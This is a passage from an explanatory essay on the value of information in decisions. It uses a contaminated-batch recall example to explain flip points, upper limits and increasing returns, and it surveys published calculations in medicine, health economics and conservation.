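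The arithmetic is easiest when Q is equally likely to be anywhere within a distance w of the present probability. Let d be the distance from the present probability to the flip point. If w is no larger than d, nothing the study finds can change the choice. If w is larger, the values past the flip point cover a length of w − d out of a total range of 2w, and on average they are (w − d)/2 past it. Multiplying these gives

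value = (B + H)(w − d)²/(4w).

For the firm, d is 0.10.

| Half-width w | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flip | 0 | 4.5% | 8.3% | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| Value | 0 | $23 | $83 | $417 | $1,250 | $3,333 |

Because w − d is squared, the value grows very slowly at first. Reaching 0.02 beyond the flip point instead of 0.01 nearly quadruples it, but only from $23 to $83. A study that could only just change the firm's decision is therefore worth almost nothing.

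### A limit set by the spread

The firm can put an upper limit on the value without knowing the shape of its probability distribution for Q. Let X be the distance from the flip point to Q, positive if Q is on the same side as the present probability and negative if Q is on the other side. X has mean d and standard deviation s.

A flip gains the total stakes times −X when X is negative, and there is no gain otherwise. So the quantity to average is max(−X, 0), which always equals (|X| − X)/2. Its mean is half the difference between the mean of |X| and d. The mean of |X| can't be larger than the square root of the mean of X², and the mean of X² is s² + d². Therefore

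value ≤ (B + H)(√(s² + d²) − d)/2.

The right-hand side is largest when d is 0, where it equals (B + H)s/2. After refinement, the expected advantage of acting is (B + H)(Q − t), which has a standard deviation of (B + H)s. A refinement is therefore worth at most half that standard deviation.

| Refinement, starting from 0.50 | Spread | Value | Limit | Half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
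| Study of the cleaning logs | 0.05 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Normal belief | 0.10 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 5 |
| Work that ends at 0.30 or 0.70 | 0.20 | 5 | 6.2 | 10 |
| 80% kit | 0.30 | 10 | 10.8 | 15 |
| Perfect test | 0.50 | 20 | 20.5 | 25 |

A refinement reaches the limit exactly when every possible Q is equally far from the flip point. For example, a study with a 25% chance of ending at 0.20 and a 75% chance of ending at 0.60 has a mean of 0.50, and its value and its limit are both 5.

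Under a looser rule of thumb, one should never pay more than one standard deviation of the payoff difference to learn which of two options is better, or more than half of one if the distribution is symmetric. The proof above shows that the half-standard-deviation limit holds even without symmetry. The rule can also be far too generous because it doesn't account for how far ahead the better option is. Suppose the firm expects Q to be between 0.50 and 0.60, with all values equally likely. The advantage of a recall is then between 10 and 20, with a standard deviation of about 2.9. The looser rule allows the firm to pay up to 2.9, or 1.4 in the symmetric version. The limit with d included is 0.14, and the true value is zero, since the firm will recall the batch whatever it finds.

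When the spread s is small compared with the distance d, the limit is close to (B + H)s²/(4d), so halving the spread cuts the limit to about a quarter.

### Why the value is highest when the choice is closest

Refinement is worth most to a chooser who has no preference between the two actions. Bickel credits Abraham Mehrez and Alan Stulman with showing this for perfect information in 1982, and L. P. Fatti with extending it to imperfect information in 1987. Both results compare problems whose payoff distributions differ only by a shift up or down. Delquié (2008), in *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference*, proved it under weaker conditions and for any attitude to risk, if value means the gain in expected utility. The information is worth less the more strongly the chooser prefers one action.

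In the recall problem, the choice flips at a probability of 0.40. If the present probability were 0.01 further from that point, and refinement could still move the estimate by the same amounts, every estimate that would have crossed 0.40 would end up 0.01 less far past it. Those that would have crossed by less than 0.01 would no longer cross. Both effects lower the value of refining.

The same is true of any test with fixed error rates, although how far it moves the probability depends on the starting point. Measured against always shipping, the firm's expected gain without the test stays the same as the probability rises to 0.40, then grows by 1 for each extra percentage point. With the test, the gain grows by between 0 and 1 per point throughout, because the firm recalls after some results and ships after others. The value of the test is the difference between these gains, so it can't fall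 as the probability rises towards 0.40 and can't increase once the probability is past 0.40.

Delquié uses this result to explain why the value of information often rises and then falls as some feature of the problem changes steadily. For example, the value can rise and then fall as a recall becomes more expensive while the probability of contamination stays at 0.50.

| Cost of a recall | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
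|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip point | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Value of the 80% kit | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The kit and the uncertainty about the batch are unchanged. The kit is worth most when a recall costs 50, because the firm then has no reason to prefer either action.

Bickel's oil well example shows the same pattern for attitudes to risk. He measures a company's caution by its risk tolerance, a dollar figure that is lower for more cautious companies. A cautious company would accept a sure payment of less than $10 million, the well's average value, instead of drilling. The table applies his formula to the seismic survey.

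| Risk tolerance | Sure payment as good as the well | Value of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (cares only about the average) | $10 million | $0.83 million |
| $100 million | $8 million | $1.26 million |
| $20 million | 0 | $4.40 million |
| $10 million | −$10 million | $1.36 million |

Greater caution makes the survey more valuable until the company would rather walk away, and less valuable after that. Bickel values the survey at $1.86 million for a company with no preference and concludes that no attitude to risk could justify its $2 million price. But his formula gives a value of $4.40 million at a risk tolerance of $20 million, so a company with that tolerance should buy the survey.

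A hard choice may not deserve much study. It can be hard simply because the options are about equally good, and then it may matter little which one the firm picks. At a probability of 0.40, shipping and recalling both cost 40 on average. A study with a spread of 0.02 is worth only about 0.8 here, even though this is the probability at which it is worth most. The firm can still make an expensive mistake, since shipping a contaminated batch costs 60 more than recalling it. But the study can hardly reduce the chance of that mistake, because it leaves the firm almost as unsure about the batch as before.

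An easy choice can justify more work than a hard one if its stakes are larger. If every payoff were a hundred times as large and the present probability were 0.60, a study with a spread of 0.10 would be worth about 8.5, ten times as much as the study for the hard choice.

### A small amount of information can be worth nothing

In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under fairly ordinary conditions, the value per unit of information approaches zero as the amount of information does. If larger amounts are worth something, then over some range each additional unit must add more value than the one before. Economists call this a nonconcavity, because the graph of value against quantity bends upwards.

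The recall problem is a clear example of this. If a test kit's sensitivity and specificity are equal, we can call that figure its accuracy. A kit with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss.

| Accuracy | 50% | 55% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value starting from 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Value starting from 0.40 | 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 19.2 | 24 |

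When the starting probability is 0.50, the first ten percentage points of accuracy add no value, and each later point adds 0.5. When the starting probability is 0.40, every point adds 0.48.

*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the conditions behind the original theorem, which covers problems with finitely many states and test results. The probability of each test result must change smoothly as the amount of information grows from zero. Some best plan of action must also change continuously with the amount of information and, at zero information, prescribe the same action whatever the test result.

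These conditions matter because the firm can gain from a better test only by responding to the results. If it keeps to its present action, a slightly better test changes how often each result occurs, but in each state the probabilities of the results still add up to 1, so the average payoff stays the same. If a slight improvement in the test changes the action only slightly, the gain is roughly the product of two small quantities, so it shrinks to zero faster than the amount of information does. For the firm at 0.50, a slight improvement doesn't change the action at all.

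The result fails for a firm at 0.40, where even the weakest evidence is a reason to pick one action over the other. Chade and Schlee give a similar example with two equally likely states and a chooser who starts with no preference. The result also fails when a small amount of information is occasionally decisive. Suppose a laboratory has a 1% chance of finding out whether the batch is contaminated and otherwise reports nothing. This is worth 0.2, or 1% of the value of a perfect test, and a 2% chance is worth 0.4. The laboratory provides very little information on average, but the firm switches actions whenever it learns that the batch is clean.

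These increasing returns affect how people buy information. Suppose a supplier sells accuracy above 50% at a fixed price per percentage point. At 0.39 a point, a firm whose probability is 0.50 should buy a perfect test for 19.5, because the test is worth 20. At 0.41 a point, the test would cost 20.5, so the firm should buy nothing. It should never buy a test that is 60% accurate. A small price increase can therefore cut demand from 50 points to none. Chade and Schlee note that such jumps complicate economic models in which people pay for information.

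*On the Economic Value of Signals* (Bagh and Kusunose, 2019) shows that returns to information can increase over the whole range, and that a little more information can be worthless even to someone who already has an informative signal. For example, a firm at 0.50 with a 55% kit would gain nothing from improving the kit to 58%.

The value can start rising faster more than once. According to *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions*, this happens where a particular result begins to change the action, and the pattern repeats as processing continues. For example, suppose the firm at 0.50 runs three independent tests with the same accuracy. Three clear results are enough to change the choice only when that accuracy is above about 53%. At 60%, two clear results out of three become enough, and the value starts to rise faster again.

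### Two weak signals

The firm also gets increasing returns from adding tests of the same quality. A test with 57% accuracy moves the probability from 0.50 to either 0.43 or 0.57. The firm recalls the batch in both cases, so one test is worth nothing.

Suppose the firm runs two such tests, with independent errors. If both results are clear, the odds of contamination fall to (43/57)², or about 0.57 to 1, a probability of 0.363. The chance of two clear results is half of (0.57² + 0.43²), or 0.255. The pair is worth 100 × 0.255 × 0.037, or about 0.95.

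| Number of tests | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0.95 | 1.32 | 2.02 | 2.38 | 2.95 |
| Added by the last test | 0 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The gains are uneven because the firm ships only when clear results outnumber flags by at least two. With three tests, all three must be clear. With four, the firm can ship even if one result is a flag.

If each test costs 0.4, a firm that considers only one test at a time will never run any, although running both would be worth more than it costs. As with the two 80% kits, the firm can do better still by running the second test only if the first is clear. This plan is worth the same 0.95 and costs 0.6 on average, for a net gain of 0.35.

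How often this mistake matters in practice is less clear. Heckerman and colleagues criticize considering only one test at a time, but they also cite a 1968 study by G. Anthony Gorry in which doing so did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease.

### Confident, undecided and flexible choosers

The effect of a small amount of information depends on the choice someone faces. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, distinguish three cases. A confident chooser would take the same action at any probability close to the current one. An undecided chooser has two or more equally good actions. A flexible chooser can adjust the action gradually as the probability changes.

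In their example, someone is deciding whether to insure a valuable object and for how much. The policy has a fixed fee plus a price that rises with the cover. When the probability of loss is low, the fee makes insurance a bad deal, and a slight increase in the probability doesn't change that. At one probability, about 0.33 with their numbers, no insurance is exactly as good as a substantial policy. Above it, the owner buys insurance and takes more cover as the probability rises.

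Suppose a piece of information is equally likely to raise or lower the probability by ε. De Lara and Gossner show that for small ε, the information's value is zero in the confident case, proportional to ε in the undecided case and proportional to ε² in the flexible case. The recall problem has examples of the first two cases. A simple example of the flexible case is a forecaster who must state a probability and pay a fine of 100 times the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Refinement lowers the average fine by 100 times s².

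| Movement ε | Confident: recall at 0.50 | Undecided: recall at 0.40 | Flexible: forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 10 | 4 |

The forecaster uses all the evidence, but gains little from a small piece because the probability they would have stated without it was nearly right. The firm at 0.50 does not change its action when its probability moves slightly, because it has only two actions and is indifferent between them only at exactly 0.40.

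The value of a short observation also depends on how information arrives. A noisy gauge provides a continuous stream of very weak evidence. De Lara and Gossner calculate that the first moments of watching have no marginal value to a confident chooser, while for an undecided one the value per unit of time grows without limit as the watching time shrinks. An alarm that rarely sounds can move the probability a long way when it does. Suppose the probability of contamination is 0.20, so the firm plans to ship. If the alarm sounds four times as often near contaminated batches, hearing it raises the probability to 0.50 and the firm recalls, so even a short period of listening has value. If it sounds only twice as often near contaminated batches, hearing it raises the probability to 0.33, the firm still ships, and a short period of listening has no marginal value.

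*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) shows that the first small amount of information has zero marginal value for every decision-maker if the average movement in the probability shrinks faster than the amount of information does. Otherwise, that small amount is worth having for at least one decision. The test kits don't meet the condition, because each extra point of accuracy moves a probability of 0.50 by another point, and the firm at 0.40 is one decision-maker that benefits.

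### Does the shape depend on how we measure information?

Chade and Schlee show that changing the units of information doesn't remove the problem of increasing returns, even though there is no obvious unit to use. If someone measured accuracy on a stretched scale, the price per unit would change to match, and the firm would still want either a very good test or none.

Some economic models avoid the problem by using the number of observations as the measure of information. In Richard Kihlstrom's 1974 model of a consumer learning about a product's quality, the first observations are valuable and demand changes smoothly with price. But Chade and Schlee give a counterexample, with payoffs that have no upper limit, in which the value rises ever faster with the number of observations. They also note Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith's proof that extra observations eventually add less and less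 when there are finitely many states and actions.

In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) measures the amount of information by how far it moves the probability on average, giving extra weight to large movements, for example by squaring the distance. He also assumes that, for each amount, the chooser gets the most useful evidence of that amount. Under these assumptions, the first small amount is always worth something. Returns never increase, and with two actions they strictly diminish.

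If we measure information by squared distance, the amount is s². The following refinements all have a spread of 0.05, so they contain the same amount of information.

| Possible values of Q, starting from 0.50 | Value |
|---|---|
| 0.45 or 0.55, equally likely | 0 |
| A 1% chance of learning the state, otherwise 0.50 | 0.20 |
| A 5.3% chance of 0.288, otherwise 0.512 | 0.59 |

The last is the most useful evidence with this spread, and its value equals the limit derived above. Doubling s² raises that limit to 1.12, and doubling s² again raises it to 2.07, so the limit less than doubles each time.

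Whitmeyer also considers the opposite assumption, that for each amount of evidence, the chooser gets the least useful kind. The first small amount is then worthless at almost every starting probability. In the recall problem, the only exception between 0 and 1 is 0.40. Radner and Stiglitz themselves pointed out that the result depends on how one measures information.

If the firm buys a cheaper version of a test, it usually gets a less accurate one, which moves the probability a little every time and has increasing returns. Searching for a rare but decisive fact, such as a record that the line was sterilized just before this batch, is closer to Whitmeyer's efficient evidence. The search will usually find nothing, but it may be a better use of a small budget.

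### A small share of large stakes

A small fraction of a large sum can still be more than a study costs. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand makes the refinement worth a thousand times as much. The table uses the normal formula with a spread of 0.10.

| c | Value per $1 million of total stakes | Total stakes at which a $5,000 study breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $39,900 | $125,000 |
| 0.5 | $19,800 | $253,000 |
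| 1 | $8,300 | $600,000 |
| 2 | $850 | $5.9 million |
| 3 | $38 | $131 million |

A company that would lose hundreds of millions of dollars by choosing wrongly could sensibly pay for this study even at a distance of three spreads. When one result can guide many decisions, their stakes also add up.

The normal formula is least reliable when the present probability is far from the flip point. Suppose the present probability is 0.70 and the flip point is 0.40. Increasing the spread from 0.10 to 0.12 makes the calculated value about six times as high. If the present probability were at the flip point, the same change would raise the value by only a fifth. The shape of the belief about Q matters even more. If Q were equally likely to take any value in a range, with a spread of 0.10, it could not fall below about 0.53, so the study would be worth nothing. But if Q had a 2.6% chance of falling to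 0.08 and otherwise rose slightly to 0.716, the spread would still be 0.10 and the study would be worth about $8,100 per $1 million of total stakes, more than 200 times the normal figure.

A company with large stakes and a clear preference should therefore ask what the study could find that would completely overturn its estimate, and how likely that finding is, rather than rely on a typical error in the estimate.

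## How large has the value been in worked cases?

In published calculations, the value of perfect information ranges from under 1% of the expected payoff to almost three times the gain from acting on present knowledge. Most of these figures are for resolving all the uncertainty in a model, not just one probability, and many involve more than two actions. They are mostly upper bounds, because no real study would remove all the uncertainty.

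### Half a patient in a thousand

The heart attack calculation by Sadatsafavi and colleagues is the closest to the recall problem, because it estimates the value of better probabilities for a choice between two actions. The treatment threshold was 2%. A model fitted to a different sample of 1,000 patients would have produced somewhat different risks, placing some patients on the other side of the threshold.

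To find out how much this matters, the team drew 1,000 samples from the same patients, at random with repeats allowed, and fitted a new model to each. They then assumed each new model in turn was correct and calculated how much better doctors would do by following it instead of the original. The average gain was 0.5 per 1,000 patients, on the scale where treating a patient who would die counts as 1.

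Whether that is a lot depends on the comparison.

| Compared with | Amount per 1,000 patients | Gain of 0.5 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Total stakes | 1,020 | 0.05% |
| Net benefit of following the original model | 48.4 | 1% |
| What the original model adds to treating everyone | 0.6 | 87% (from unrounded figures) |

The average patient's risk is 6.7%, far above the threshold, so treating everyone is already close to the best policy and the model adds little. The correct risks would also add little, but the gain from them is nearly as large as the gain from the model, so the last percentage is high.

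Sadatsafavi and colleagues prefer this last comparison. They suggest that if knowing the correct risks would add about as much value as the model already does, its developers should regard the uncertainty as substantial. That seems a sensible test of whether a model is ready for use, but it can't show whether more data would be worth the price. To judge that, the developers need to multiply the gain per patient by the number of future patients. For 100,000 patients, the correct risks would be worth as much as treating 50 more people who would otherwise die.

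The value also depends on the threshold. It was highest between 10% and 30%, where treating everyone is no longer the obvious choice.

### A cheap programme and an expensive one

*The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* (Kruger, Brennan and colleagues, 2014) studies a website that encourages new university students to eat better, exercise, drink less and avoid smoking. The choice is whether to fund it. The threshold is £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health or the equivalent), because British health economists often count a programme as worthwhile if it costs less than that.

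The team considered the choice twice, once with the full cost of developing the website and once with only the cost of introducing it at another university. The expected health gain in both cases was 0.0128 of a quality-adjusted life year per student, worth about £255 at the threshold.

| Per student | Full development | Introduction elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £292 | £20 |
| Expected net benefit | −£36 | £236 |
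| Chance that it is worthwhile | 38% | 97% |
| Value of perfect information | £39 | £1.71 |

464,891 people started university in the UK in 2012. Across all of them, perfect information would be worth £18.3 million for the first decision and about £795,000 for the second.

For the second decision, £1.71 is 0.7% of the expected net benefit. The £39 for the first decision can't be expressed this way, because without more information the health department would turn the programme down and its expected net benefit would be zero. The £39 is 13% of the programme's cost.

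These figures are the value of perfect information, which here means knowing every input to the model, much more than a single probability. Kruger and colleagues were unsure how much the website changes each habit, how long the change lasts, and how each habit affects the risk of death. They drew 5,000 random sets of values for all the inputs and ran the model with each set. For the first decision, the most valuable inputs to learn were the website's effect on exercise and the chance that non-smokers take up smoking without the website.

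The uncertainty is nearly the same in the two decisions, so almost all of the difference in value comes from how far each mean net benefit is from zero, where the best choice changes. The normal formula shows this fairly well. If net benefit is normally distributed, the first decision's mean of −£36 and 38% chance of being positive imply a standard deviation of about £121, and the second decision's figures imply about £130. The means are therefore 0.3 and 1.8 standard deviations from zero, and the formula gives values of £32 and £1.78. These values are rough, but the formula needs only two numbers for each decision, while the full calculation took 5,000 runs of a model with dozens of inputs.

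The same thing happens within a single study when the analyst varies the threshold. *Testing and Treating Women after Unsuccessful Conservative Treatments for Overactive Bladder* compares ways of deciding who should have urodynamics, a test of how the bladder works. In one of its two analyses, the value of perfect information spikes at a threshold of £12,700 per quality-adjusted life year, where the best strategy switches between testing all the women and testing only those with a history of mixed incontinence.

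At the usual £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year, perfect information was worth £98 million over the whole population in the first analysis and £40 million in the second. Changing the outcome to women successfully treated, valued at £28,000 each, reversed the order, giving £36 million in the first analysis and £77 million in the second. The study concludes that values this large make further research worthwhile, which goes a bit too far, because they are only upper limits on what that research could be worth.

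### Far above a low threshold

In a charity example with round numbers, a donor can fund a risky project that saves 1,000,000 lives if it works and none if it doesn't, or a safe one that saves 10,000 for certain. The risky project saves more lives on average if its chance of working is above 1%. The donor thinks the chance is 10%, so they expect it to save 100,000 lives on average.

Learning whether the project works would help only if it doesn't, which has a probability of 90%. The donor would then switch and save 10,000 lives instead of none. Perfect information therefore adds 0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000 lives to the expected 100,000, an increase of 9%. Those 9,000 lives are 0.9% of the total stakes.

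Refining the 10% is worth much less. If the refined estimate would fall between 2% and 18%, the donor would fund the risky project whatever the result, so refining it is worth nothing. If refining had a 20% chance of lowering the estimate to 0.5%, it would be worth 1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.005 = 1,000 lives, or 1% of the expected total.

### When experts know very little

Some of the highest published values come from conservation, where experts often don't know whether an action will help at all. In *Quantifying the impact of uncertainty on threat management for biodiversity*, Nicol, Brazill-Boast and colleagues (2019) studied 20 threats to 976 species and ecological communities in New South Wales, Australia. The threats included foxes, invasive grasses and frequent fires. For each threat, the choice was between managing it with the most effective method known and doing nothing.

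The payoff was the probability that a species would persist for the next 100 years. The calculation left out the cost of management, so managing a threat was the better choice whenever it raised that probability on average. The choice between the two actions therefore depends on which of two uncertain probabilities is higher, survival with management or survival without it, rather than on whether a single probability crosses a fixed threshold.

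The team invited 261 experts to contribute, and 66 did. For each group of similar species, the experts gave low, high and best estimates of persistence with and without management, and of how well management would control the threat. The team turned these into probability distributions and averaged them across the experts.

Acting on present knowledge raised each species' probability of persistence by 3.3 percentage points on average. Perfect information would add another 9.3 points. This is 9.3% of the largest possible stakes, the difference between certain loss and certain survival, but about 2.8 times the gain from present knowledge.

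Research tended to be of little value for threats that were good candidates for management. Experts understood invasive plants fairly well and expected management to help, so more information would seldom change the choice. The one expert who assessed fire expected almost nothing from managing it but was very unsure, and perfect information was worth 14.8 points per species. Across the 972 species and communities that fire affects, that adds up to about 144 more persisting. Nicol and colleagues think this result is likely to hold even though it relies on one expert, because other research has documented the uncertainty about fire and most of the total comes from the number of species affected.

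Learning how well management controls a threat was worth almost nothing. Management always controls a threat at least as well as doing nothing, so no finding about its effectiveness would be a reason to stop. Learning how the species would respond was worth about 6 points, because some might do better if left alone. Learning how they would fare without management was worth about as much.

The highest values in the study are close to the value of perfect information under complete ignorance. If an expert considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely for persistence with management, and likewise for persistence without it, and treats the two as independent, perfect information is worth one-sixth, or 16.7 points. The study's figure for three groups of birds threatened by feral cats was 16 points.

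The benchmark depends heavily on the assumption that persistence with management is independent of persistence without it, though a species that is safe without management is probably safe with it too. If management always raised persistence by exactly 2 points, the experts could be just as unsure about each figure, but they would always manage the threat, so perfect information would be worth nothing. Information is valuable only if they are uncertain about the difference between the actions, and a wide range for each action's result doesn't guarantee that.

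### What the manager is trying to achieve

Li, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Weighing the unknowns*, calculated which insect a manager should release against musk thistle, a spiny weed that keeps livestock from grazing. The manager has four possible actions, including releasing no insect. The payoff is the thistle's yearly growth rate, which the manager wants as low as possible. The population shrinks if the rate is below 1.

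The manager faces a new invasion and doesn't know whether the thistle will grow as it does in Australia, New Zealand or the United States. The three possibilities are equally likely.

| Release | Australia | New Zealand | United States | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | 2.68 | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| Receptacle weevil | 0.93 | 2.14 | 1.50 | 1.52 |
| Root-crown weevil | 0.50 | 2.47 | 0.72 | 1.23 |
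| Gallfly | 0.59 | 1.31 | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| Best insect for each place | 0.50 | 1.31 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Without more information, the manager should release the gallfly, which gives an average rate of 0.99. Knowing which place the invasion resembles would lower the average rate to 0.84. The value of perfect information is 0.15, or 14.9% of the rate without it.

This problem reduces to the same form as the recall. Only the root-crown weevil and the gallfly are ever the best choice, and the weevil is best in both Australia and the United States, so the choice depends only on whether the thistle will grow as it does in New Zealand. If it will, the gallfly is better by 1.16. If not, the gallfly is worse by 0.22 on average. With B = 1.16 and H = 0.22, the flip point is 0.16, and the present probability that the thistle will grow as it does in New Zealand is one in three. By the rule for two states,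 perfect information is worth two-thirds of 0.22, which gives the same 0.15, or 11% of the total stakes.

But the result depends on taking the average growth rate as the aim. Suppose the manager only wants the thistle population to shrink and doesn't care how fast. The root-crown weevil achieves this in Australia and the United States, the gallfly does so only in Australia, and no single insect is enough in New Zealand. The same table then leads to a different recommendation, releasing the root-crown weevil, and perfect information is worth nothing because no other insect would do better anywhere.

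Li and colleagues also ran a larger version that allows for uncertainty about how well each insect works. They collected results from 17 publications and combined three levels of effectiveness for each insect, which gave 27 combinations for each of the three places. Perfect information now lowered the growth rate by 15.6%. Learning only which place the invasion resembles lowered it by 8.5%, and learning only how well the insects work lowered it by 10.5%. These two reductions add up to more than 15.6% because either kind of information can be enough for the manager to avoid some of the same bad choices.

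*Using social values in the prioritization of research* (Falcy, 2021) shows how much the penalty for a mistake affects the value of perfect information in a fishery. A manager sets the share of fish to catch each year, and the ideal share depends on how productive the population is, which nobody knows exactly. The manager has many possible actions, and there is no single flip point. Falcy compared two penalties for missing the ideal share. For a miss of ten percentage points, the steep penalty is 0.63 and the lenient one is 0.02. Perfect information is worth much less under the lenient penalty, even though the biology and the uncertainty are the same.

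A separate steelhead trout model in the same paper has nine possible harvest rates. Learning how many fish survive to age six had no value under any of the three payoff functions. Survival in the first two years mattered more, but whether first-year or second-year survival was more worth knowing depended on the payoff function and on how uncertain the estimates already were.

### Low and high values in conservation

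The review *Using the Value of Information to improve conservation decision making* identified 30 studies that had applied these methods to biodiversity, out of 1,225 references found in its search. It describes three in detail: Costello and colleagues (2010) on Californian marine reserves, Runge and colleagues (2011) on whooping cranes, and Maxwell and colleagues (2015) on koalas. Another of the 30 is a 2009 calculation for North Sea herring by Mäntyniemi and colleagues, which *Optimal design of observational studies* (2016) also summarizes.

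| Decision | What was uncertain | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| How heavily to fish herring | Which of two population models is right | 240 million Norwegian crowns, or 1.6% of the expected payoff |
| How to divide a budget between three ways of protecting koalas | Survival, birth rates and the effect of habitat | At most 1.7% of the budget |
| Where to fish and where to set up reserves | Where ocean currents carry fish larvae | 11% of fishing profit |
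| Which of seven actions would help cranes breed | Which of eight explanations is right | About 0 for three goals, 25.7% for the fourth |

None of these cases has just two actions, but the herring case has two states, each represented by a population model. In one model, the number of young fish levels off as the number of parents increases, and in the other it peaks and then falls. The 1.6% for herring looks small only because it is a share of an expected payoff of about 15 billion crowns.

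Unusually, the koala study expressed the value as a budget saving, because its aim, a higher population growth rate, has no price. It calculated how much smaller a budget could achieve the same growth rate if there were no uncertainty, and the saving was never above 1.7%. Nearly all of the saving came from removing uncertainty about the numbers in the model rather than about its form.

The crane case is the most interesting because people acted on the result. A reintroduced flock in the United States was failing to breed, and experts had eight explanations, ranging from poor nutrition to harassment by black flies. For three of the four goals, the same action was best under most explanations, so finding the right explanation would hardly improve the choice. For the fourth goal, the number of chicks that survive to fly, the best action depended on the explanation. The analysis found that it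 would be most valuable to learn about the effects of flies and human disturbance. Researchers then ran an experiment on the flies, which strongly supported the fly explanation, and the agencies moved their reintroduction efforts to places with fewer flies.

That kind of follow-up is hard to find in the literature. According to *Using the Value of Information to improve conservation decision making*, it was unclear whether and how the papers had informed management.

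The percentages in the table shouldn't be averaged. One is a share of a budget, another is a share of profit, and the cranes' 25.7% is on a scale that experts used for a single goal. A share of the payoff can also change when the decision doesn't. If the firm in the recall problem earned 1,000 from other products whatever it did with the batch, perfect information would still be worth 20, but that would be about 2% of the firm's expected profit instead of half of its expected cost.

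### Random problems and chosen ones

Generating decisions at random avoids relying on other people's choice of cases. Holden, Akinlotan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Why shouldn't I collect more data?* to explain why calculated values of information are so often lower than ecologists expect. Perfect information was worth nothing in half of their random problems with two actions and two states.

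This is expected with random payoffs. Each action is equally likely to be better in each state, so half the time one action dominates the other by being better in both states.

In the other half, the value was positive but usually low. Holden and colleagues also proved that the value is never more than half of the largest gap between the two actions' payoffs in either state. This follows from the rule for two states, because the value peaks at BH/(B + H), which is at most half of the larger of B and H. In the recall problem, the peak is 24 and half of the larger gap is 30.

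The rule also gives the average value of perfect information. Plotted against the present probability, this value forms a triangle, so its average is half its peak if the present probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. For the recall, the average is 12. Whatever the payoffs, the average can't be more than an eighth of the total stakes, and most refinements are worth only a fraction of it.

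But neither real decisions nor published cases are drawn at random. Analysts look for problems that people disagree about, where the options seem close and the uncertainty seems troubling, and information is worth most in those problems. They have little reason to write about a choice in which one action is better whatever happens. Published values of information are therefore higher than those of ordinary decisions.

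Other habits probably lower the reported values. A detailed calculation needs data, so analysts tend to work on problems that someone has already studied. Li and colleagues chose musk thistle because earlier research had provided plenty of information about it. Kruger and colleagues did their calculation after a trial with 1,445 students, which had already removed some of the uncertainty. Holden and colleagues found that the value usually rises with the number of actions and states, so an analyst who simplifies a decision to two of each may also lower the result. It isn't clear which of these effects is larger.

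The cases also come from a fairly small group of researchers. Of the 30 conservation papers in the review, 18 had at least one author who worked for the US Department of the Interior. Twenty-seven of the 30 calculated the value of perfect information, but only six calculated the value of a study that someone might actually carry out.

Even for the same decision about the same disease, the analyst's assumptions about the uncertainty can largely determine the estimated value. Sadatsafavi and colleagues took their 1,000 patients from a trial with 40,830 to show what happens with a sample of ordinary size. With the full trial, the value at the 2% threshold fell from 0.5 per 1,000 patients to less than 0.01. With only 250 patients, the model was typically no better than treating everyone the same, so the ratio of the value to what the model adds was infinite.

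As in the recall problem, the assumed spread matters most when one option is well ahead. In the student health programme, doubling the standard deviation of the net benefit would raise the value given by the normal formula for full development from £32 to £79. For introducing the website elsewhere, the same change would raise it from £1.78 to about £26, or 14 times as much.

The published value of perfect information, £1.71, leaves out some doubts, including whether healthier habits only lengthen life and don't otherwise improve its quality. When Kruger and colleagues assumed this in a separate check, the cost of introducing the website elsewhere rose from £1,545 to £44,916 per quality-adjusted year, far above the £20,000 threshold, which would reverse the decision. If the assumption had a 10% chance of being true, the value of perfect information would be at least £2.60. That is still small,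 because a programme that costs £20 per student can't waste much money, but it is about 50% more than the published figure.

The marine reserve study has a similar gap, because it allowed for uncertainty about where the larvae drift but treated the rest of its fish model as known. *Using the Value of Information to improve conservation decision making* notes that values are often smaller than one might expect, and raises two possible explanations, that people expect too much of information or that analysts consider too little of the uncertainty. Values in the random problems were usually low even though nobody could have left any uncertainty out of them, which suggests that people do expect too much. Analysts may also have considered too little uncertainty in the real cases, since they had to decide which uncertainties to include in each one.

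## What makes the value larger, and can it be negative?

So far the firm has made one choice between two actions, waited for results at no cost, and cared only about the average amount of money it made. Changing any of these conditions can make the same information worth far more or far less. In a few cases, even free information has negative value.

### One finding for many batches

Suppose further work could leave the probability of contamination anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70, with every value equally likely. For one batch, the work is worth 1.25. But if it is about the factory's contamination rate, and the firm will make a thousand batches at that same unknown rate, the firm can use one finding for every decision. The work is then worth 1,250, or $1.25 million. A study that costs 100 costs far more than it is worth for one batch, but it pays for itself after 80 batches.

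A perfect test of the first batch is worth 20 for that batch, sixteen times as much as the study. But it reveals little about the other 999 batches, so the firm would have to keep buying tests.

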